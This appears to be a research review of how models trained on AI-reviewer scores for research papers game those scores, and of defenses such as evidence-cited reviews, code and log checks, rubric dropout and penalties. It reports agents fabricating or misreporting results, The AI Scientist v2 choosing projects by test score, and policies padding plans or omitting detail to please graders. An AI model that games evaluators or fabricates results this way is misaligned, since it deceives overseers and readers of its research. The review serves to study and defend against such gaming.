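Training on a rubric can also produce real improvements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. They used LLMs to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for each goal should meet. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans, counting a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, which ruled out vague proposals, overlooked flaws and wasted effort. Plans longer than 750 words lost reward.

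Machine learning experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each expert had 45 minutes per pair, for a total of 225 hours.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Sounder | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
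| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is a substantial gain by human judgment, including in soundness. The trained model won 31 to 2 on the goals where all three experts agreed. But the form defined soundness as a more thorough investigation, such as one that checks for confounders and competing explanations, and a policy could imitate thoroughness by adding steps. The low feasibility score suggests that the model did add some unnecessary steps. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' belief that they would lead to better results is untested.

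The grades during training show the same problem developing. The frozen grader's scores for economy rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model whose grades didn't count toward the reward, fell. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 for their main results, so the experts saw plans from before the overall scores diverged.

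The length limit, the guidelines against flaws and the early stop are all plausible reasons why this training pleased human experts while the medical training displeased the judges who had no rubric. In tests on a smaller model, leaving out the general guidelines reduced the share of criteria met from 29.7% to 19.8%, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. But Claude Sonnet 4 applied those same guidelines when grading, which put the model trained without them at a disadvantage. The two studies also differ in their tasks, models and judges, and the medical one had no human judges of overall quality.

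### Agents that saw reviews without training on them

Seeing a review doesn't necessarily lead agents to game it. In each of two projects for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and write up the result. The agents knew that reviewers would judge them by NeurIPS standards, and they could get reviews from other LLMs as they worked. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, with overall ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6.

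Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the logs of their model calls and found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents usually started with appealing claims, dropped them when the tests failed, and reported the negative results. Assistant agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

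The papers still weren't sound. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could exist, which its expert reviewer called a huge leap. The other reviewer thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Some of the study's collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, but the definition required deception.

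The agents also responded to criticism of their papers' soundness by changing the text more than the research. They narrowed their claims and added caveats until one expert called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". In both projects, they gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

This is good news about how one model behaved when it could see its reviews. A later run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honest negative result. But the models were never trained on the reviews. An agent whose caveats lower its scores may keep adding them for the rest of the project, but training on those scores would gradually teach it to leave them out. Two projects are also too few to rule out behavior that is rare at first and becomes common only because training rewards it.

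Other systems do raise their scores with the help of reviews. Without repeated feedback from its reviewer, *AppliedScientist* improved its papers' review scores much less, although it could still search the literature, write code and run experiments. Those scores can't show whether the feedback led to better research or to papers that suited the reviewer.

### The missing comparison

The direct test would be to train one policy on overall ratings and another on soundness ratings, then compare their papers. No published experiment appears to have done this. All claims so far about the effect of switching rewards are therefore inferred from reviewers' sensitivities, searches that selected on the overall rating, or training on other tasks.

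A few studies come close to testing a separate reward for soundness. *LDC* (2024) trains separate reward models for the novelty, feasibility and effectiveness of research ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that raising the weight on novelty in that system from 1 to 4 increased novelty scores from 6.4 to 7.3 and reduced feasibility scores from 6.1 to 4.9. Emphasizing one criterion can clearly damage another, but neither of these is soundness, and an idea has no results to support it. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate policy on each of several LLM raters' preferences and has every rater compare the policies. This design would fit the question if the rewards differed by criterion instead of by rater. Ryu and colleagues do train a model on soundness, but that model is the reviewer.

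A proper comparison would start both policies from the same model and give them the same research problems, reviewer and amount of training. The policies would have to run experiments as well as write papers. If they could only rewrite text, real soundness couldn't improve, so the study could detect gaming but not the benefit a soundness reward is meant to bring. Experts with access to each paper's code and data would judge its soundness without knowing which policy had written it.

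The researchers would also need to count features such as hedges, ablations and theorems, and have experts judge how many of the ablations were informative. If the soundness policy earned higher soundness ratings and produced more uninformative ablations, but experts found its research no sounder, the gaming would have moved. If experts also found the research sounder, the result would be mixed, as in most rows of the effort model's table.

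The rating scales could distort the comparison. Soundness usually has four possible scores and the overall rating up to ten, so two drafts will tie on soundness more often, and a policy learns nothing from a tie. A policy trained on soundness might then seem to game less only because it had learned less. To make the comparison fair, the researchers would have to average several reviews per draft or train that policy for longer.

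Li, Zhang and colleagues could run a smaller experiment almost immediately by repeating the abstract search, which cost about $1 per paper, with the soundness rating as the score to maximize. Comparing the two searches on the same papers, including failed searches, would show whether the soundness rating is harder to inflate than the overall rating when each is the target. The comparison couldn't show whether rewarding soundness leads to better research, because every version of a paper would report the same experiments.

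## Tying soundness scores to evidence

A reviewer can give a paper a 3 for soundness without pointing to anything that justifies it, so tone and general appearance can influence the score. Several designs try to tie the score more closely to evidence, so that it is easier to score well by doing the research properly than by imitating it. Most of their tests used finished papers whose authors weren't trying to beat the new check. Such tests show whether a check can spot problems, but not whether it would still work once a model was trained to score well on it.

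### Judging specific concerns instead of giving a rating

PaperCritic, the AI reviewer that Ryu and colleagues trained on soundness alone, lists specific concerns about a paper instead of rating it. Graders count each concern as correct if its premises agree with the paper or with knowledge of the field, and as important if it casts at least moderate doubt on a main claim or on the central evidence for one.

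The dataset contains 23,215 concerns about 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023. GPT-5.4 labeled 27% of them both correct and important. To check these labels, three PhD students judged 226 concerns about seven papers. On average, the model's labels correlated with the students' labels at 0.624, and the students' labels correlated with one another at 0.597. The model's labels matched the students' about as well as the students' matched one another, but neither correlation is high.

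About 52% of the LLM-written concerns received the good label, compared with about 12% of those from human reviewers. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality. But GPT-5.2 wrote the LLM concerns, and a grader from the same model family may favor the kind of criticism that GPT-5.2 produces.

A model with four billion parameters first learned to imitate the good concerns. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each review by its F1 score:

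$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the review's concerns that are correct and important. Recall, $R$, is the share of the dataset's good concerns about that paper that the review also raises. Suppose the dataset has six good concerns about a paper. A review that raises eight concerns, four of them good, and covers three of the dataset's six has $P = R = 0.5$ and scores 0.5. A review whose only concern is one of the six has $P = 1$ but $R = 1/6$, and scores 0.29.

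These are the average results on 100 test papers, in percent, with GPT-5.4 as the grader:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |

The best of the conventional training methods Ryu and colleagues tried on the same small model reached an F1 of 23.7. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. The interval for its lead over Opus 5 only just excludes zero. Opus 5 found many more of the known problems but mixed them with weaker complaints. PaperCritic also improved at reviewing papers from *Nature*-family journals. Its F1 on a benchmark from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) rose from 22.7 before training to 58.7.

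The tests so far evaluate PaperCritic only as a reviewer. If its concerns were used to reward a model that writes papers, confident wording should help less, because adding "clearly" to a sentence doesn't answer a specific objection. Hedging might even raise the reward instead of lowering it, since a more modest claim leaves less to object to. The model could then learn to claim almost nothing, so the reward would also need to depend on how significant the claims are.

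Counting concerns would give nearly every paper the same score, because PaperCritic raised an average of 8.0 per test paper after a cut-off at eight. A designer would instead need a grader to judge, for every draft, how correct and serious each concern is.

Training also changed how the reviewer writes. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its concerns before reinforcement learning and in 72% of them afterward. Concerns with this phrase were more often correct, perhaps because a question makes fewer claims that could be wrong than an accusation does. Asking questions is a reasonable way to raise doubts, but the change shows that a reviewer, like an author, can adapt its wording to its grader.

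### Avoiding concerns by leaving out detail

Authors could probably avoid some concerns by saying less. A reviewer can easily and correctly object if a paper admits that the team tried 50 settings for its own method and two for the baseline, but has to notice the omission first if the paper doesn't mention tuning. PaperCritic's requests for missing evidence may help, but LLM reviewers have a poor record of noticing omissions. In Litvak's test, the errors that every system missed were all deletions.

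A direct test would be to delete disclosures like this from a set of papers and compare the number of valid concerns before and after. If the number fell, the reward would be encouraging authors to conceal weaknesses.

A scoring rubric can list required disclosures and penalize a blank item more than an unflattering answer. If a paper loses 2 points for unequal tuning and 3 for saying nothing about tuning, an author who tuned unequally scores higher by admitting it. This removes the incentive to omit, but each kind of paper needs its own well-written list. A policy trained on these scores could still invent an answer, so someone has to compare the answers with the experiment's records.

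### Making the reviewer show its evidence

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) describe a reviewer that logs claims, questions and findings as it reads. The system rejects any strength or weakness in the final review that doesn't cite entries in that log, so general praise for rigor is no longer enough.

Two human reviewers checked 120 points from reviews of 30 papers. The cited entries supported 98.3% of the points, and 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Typical mistakes were numbers taken from the wrong row or column of a table. On 115 papers with errors that Dycke and Gurevych planted, the reviewer mentioned 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative. It sometimes recorded an error in its log but left it out of the review.

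This method needs several model calls per paper instead of one. A larger limitation is that its evidence still comes from the manuscript, so it does little against an invented ablation table, which is easy to cite. The training reward also includes agreement with human reviewers' overall scores, which could bring back their biases.

### Checking logs and code

A reviewer needs more than the paper to catch invented or selectively reported results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that run experiments and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one experiment, the systems chose among five candidate projects. When the researchers altered the results so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test results, The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 49% of 200 trials. It never chose the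 worst project when the results were unaltered. Selecting by test score makes a method look better than it is, and readers of the paper see only the chosen project.

Luo and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect four kinds of problem, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well. For each kind, they used 200 projects, half of which had the problem.

| Problem | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
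|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Results selected after testing | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, to 74.0%. The paper-only figure is low partly because the researchers deliberately planted some problems by editing the code and logs, so a reader of the paper may have had nothing to find. That is a realistic test of detecting fabrication, but it doesn't measure how well a careful reader would do with more visible faults.

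The false alarms would be a serious nuisance in practice. If one project in ten had a given problem, a check that catches 78% of the projects with the problem and wrongly flags 30% of those without it would be right about only 22% of the projects it flagged.

Other systems run the code instead of just reading it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, AI reviewers are told to run a paper's code if they can, and they may write more code to check their own criticisms. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) splits each paper into claims and checks them against the literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the code. A run's result counts only if its dataset, metric and model match those in the claim.

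Across 300 papers, this system accepted 6.8% of the claims that annotators considered flawed or questionable. Codex, a general coding agent with the same instructions, accepted 15.3%. The system also accepted slightly fewer of the good claims, 77.6% compared with 81.7% for Codex.

Running the code contributed only a little to that result. Of the 28 papers with code, 14 had at least one experiment that ran to completion, and only eight yielded valid evidence about a claim. When the code was not run, the share of bad claims accepted from those 28 papers rose from 6.5% to 8.0%.

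Having a program decide each claim's status mattered more, though it is a less obvious part of the design. An LLM judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and the program then applies fixed rules. When Yue and colleagues let the LLM apply the same rules to the same evidence, it accepted 12.4% of bad claims across the full set. Applying fixed rules this way is a promising remedy for reviewers that notice a problem and accept the paper anyway, because the program can lower the score automatically.

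Running a paper's code can expose flaws that even an excellent reader of the manuscript would have trouble finding. One paper claimed to generate 3D city scenes from text instructions. When the reviewing system tried "university campus" and "industrial district", the renderer received identical descriptions for both.

The checks cost an average of $3.20 per paper in model calls, and $14.40 in total for papers with a completed experiment. At those prices, checking 10,000 drafts during training would cost $32,000 to $144,000. A designer could check a random sample instead, but would then need larger penalties to deter faking.

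### When the paper and the code disagree

A reviewer who has the code may still miss places where it differs from the paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, collected from reproduction studies and user reports, and another 543 created by editing code. The two best of 22 models found only 46.7% of the real ones.

Models had particular trouble when the paper left out an important step that was in the code. Authors trying to avoid concerns would leave out this kind of detail. A reviewer that only looks up the paper's claims in the code has no claim to lead it to the missing step. *Dude* (2026) therefore also starts from the code. One agent picks out notable parts, and another checks whether the paper describes them correctly. The system filters out trivial implementation details so that the reviewer doesn't get too many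 complaints.

Developers who train their own policy have an advantage over conferences because they control the computers that run the experiments. They can require working code with every draft and store the logs where the policy can't edit them. This should make invented results much harder to pass off as real. The policy could still run experiments that are irrelevant to its main claim, so a reviewer would still have to judge whether each ablation was worth running.

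### Training a reviewer to ignore wording

Another approach uses paired versions of papers to train the reviewer. It sees an original paper $x$, a content-preserving rewrite $x'$, and a version $\tilde{x}$ with a planted flaw. A simple loss that penalizes the wrong reactions is

$$L = \left(S(x) - S(x')\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\; m - [S(x) - S(\tilde{x})]\right)$$

where $S$ is the soundness rating and $m$ is how far the rating should fall because of the flaw. Suppose $m$ is 1. A reviewer that rates the three versions 3.0, 3.4 and 2.8 has a loss of 0.96, mostly because it barely reacts to the flaw. A reviewer that gives every paper a 3 has a loss of 1, but without the second term its loss would be zero.

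The rewrites must preserve the strength of each claim, or the reviewer would learn to miss overclaiming. Many of the confident and hedged versions from the rewriting experiments would therefore make poor training pairs. Training on suitable pairs could block the wording tricks they contain, without extra computation per draft after training. A policy might still find wording that the pairs didn't cover, and adding tables would raise the score as much as before.

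Alternatively, a designer could standardize the wording before the reviewer sees it. In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) proposes that authors submit code, data and a short list of claims, each linked to the script that tests it. The conference's AI system then runs the scripts and writes the text that reviewers read. Authors can correct the code or the list of claims, but not this text.

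In Chen's worked example, a team claims that its scheduling software reduces delays, maintains throughput and works on real 5G networks. The system limits the first claim to the artificial traffic that the team tested. It marks the second as partly supported because a baseline failed in one setting, and the third as unsupported because no script tests it.

This would remove most of the author's control over tone. But it would require running every submission, and errors by the AI writer could harm honest authors. Authors would still choose the experiments and baselines. Chen presents a plan with a hypothetical example, so it is unclear how well the plan would work. A less demanding version would have an LLM rewrite each draft in neutral prose before scoring, provided the rewrite didn't change the claims.

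### Changing the criteria during training

The best evidence about what holds up under optimization comes from training on medical and science answers, where policies could game the reward. *Rubric Dropout* tests a simple defense, which is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step. The same criteria remain for all answers to a question, so the comparison between them stays fair. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers on separate benchmarks without influencing training. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model tested, an eight-billion-parameter model.

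| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Late in training, dropout kept scores up to 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. It slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Without dropout, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires an outside judge.

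Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result in medicine than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers gave an even worse result. Most settings had only one run, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

Dropout helps counter stock features that satisfy the same generic criterion every time, and it needs no extra calls to the judge. It is less effective when several criteria are nearly the same. If three near-copies each have an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group improved the outside scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

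To use this for papers, a designer would need a long soundness checklist, because a single rating has no items to drop. Dropping items also wouldn't help against a bias that affects all of them. If a reviewer is more generous to confident papers on every item, it will be just as generous on half of them.

### Giving credit only for what is there

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) measured how often judges give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the required information while keeping the general statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

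Under their reward, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three counts. For example, an ablation table for the wrong component might get 0.9 for satisfying the criterion, 0.2 for content and 0.8 for support. Its credit would be 0.2, although the three scores average 0.63.

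On a difficult medical benchmark, a small model scored 13.0 when trained with the full method and 10.6 when trained with an ordinary rubric judge. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. However, a different training algorithm without the new reward reached 13.3, and each configuration had only one run. The checks seem to help, but these results don't show that they are essential. They also make judging require more computation, and the judge can get the two extra scores wrong too.

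### Penalizing errors

The medical rubrics that led to long, error-filled answers mostly rewarded the presence of facts. One correction is to subtract points for mistakes. Fan and Yoon do this for questions about medical abstracts, with three criteria that reward good content and three that penalize unsupported claims, overstatement and missing or generic reasoning. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of these penalties. Such criteria also take work to write, which *Rubric Dropout* gives as a reason for leaving the rubric unchanged.

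How well penalties work depends on how well the reviewer can detect errors. Suppose an ablation earns 1 point unless the reviewer flags it as fake, in which case it earns nothing and costs a penalty of $c$. If the reviewer flags a share $q$ of fake ablations, faking doesn't pay once

$$c > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

The overall detection rates from Luo and colleagues can illustrate this, although they concern other problems. A reviewer that sees only the paper flags 47% of bad cases, so the penalty has to exceed 1.13 points. But it also flags 44% of good cases, so an honest ablation would earn an average of only 0.06 points at that penalty, and hardly any policy would run one. With logs and code, the reviewer flags 78% of bad cases and 30% of good ones. The penalty then only has to exceed 0.28 points, and an honest ablation still earns an average of 0.62.

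Larger penalties therefore can't make up for a reviewer that is close to guessing. They discourage honest work almost as much as faking, and a policy would do best by writing papers that contain as little as possible to criticize.

### A required minimum for soundness

A designer could also require a minimum soundness rating before anything else counts. Suppose one draft has a 2 for soundness and a 4 for presentation, and another has a 3 and a 2. With an equally weighted sum, the first draft scores higher, 6 to 5. If soundness must be at least 3, the first draft scores zero and the second ranks higher.

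But the minimum also makes the step from 2 to 3 extremely valuable, which strengthens the incentive to use more assertive wording if that can raise the rating. A draft that has passed earns no extra reward for being sounder, and if every draft fails, the policy has nothing to learn from.

Softer versions avoid some of this. The F1 reward behaves somewhat like a minimum, because a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 give a score of 0.18, while their average is 0.5. When Ryu and colleagues rewarded precision alone, it rose to 65.0%, but recall fell to 10.3%. Fan and Yoon cap an answer's total reward at a score for how well its claims are supported overall. Below the cap, better support still increases the reward, so training still pushes the policy to improve.

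A strict minimum makes more sense for a check that wording can't influence, such as whether every number in the paper matches the logs. A draft with an invented table would then fail however rigorous it looked. The soundness rating would only affect the choice among drafts with real results, where a reviewer's mistake does less harm.
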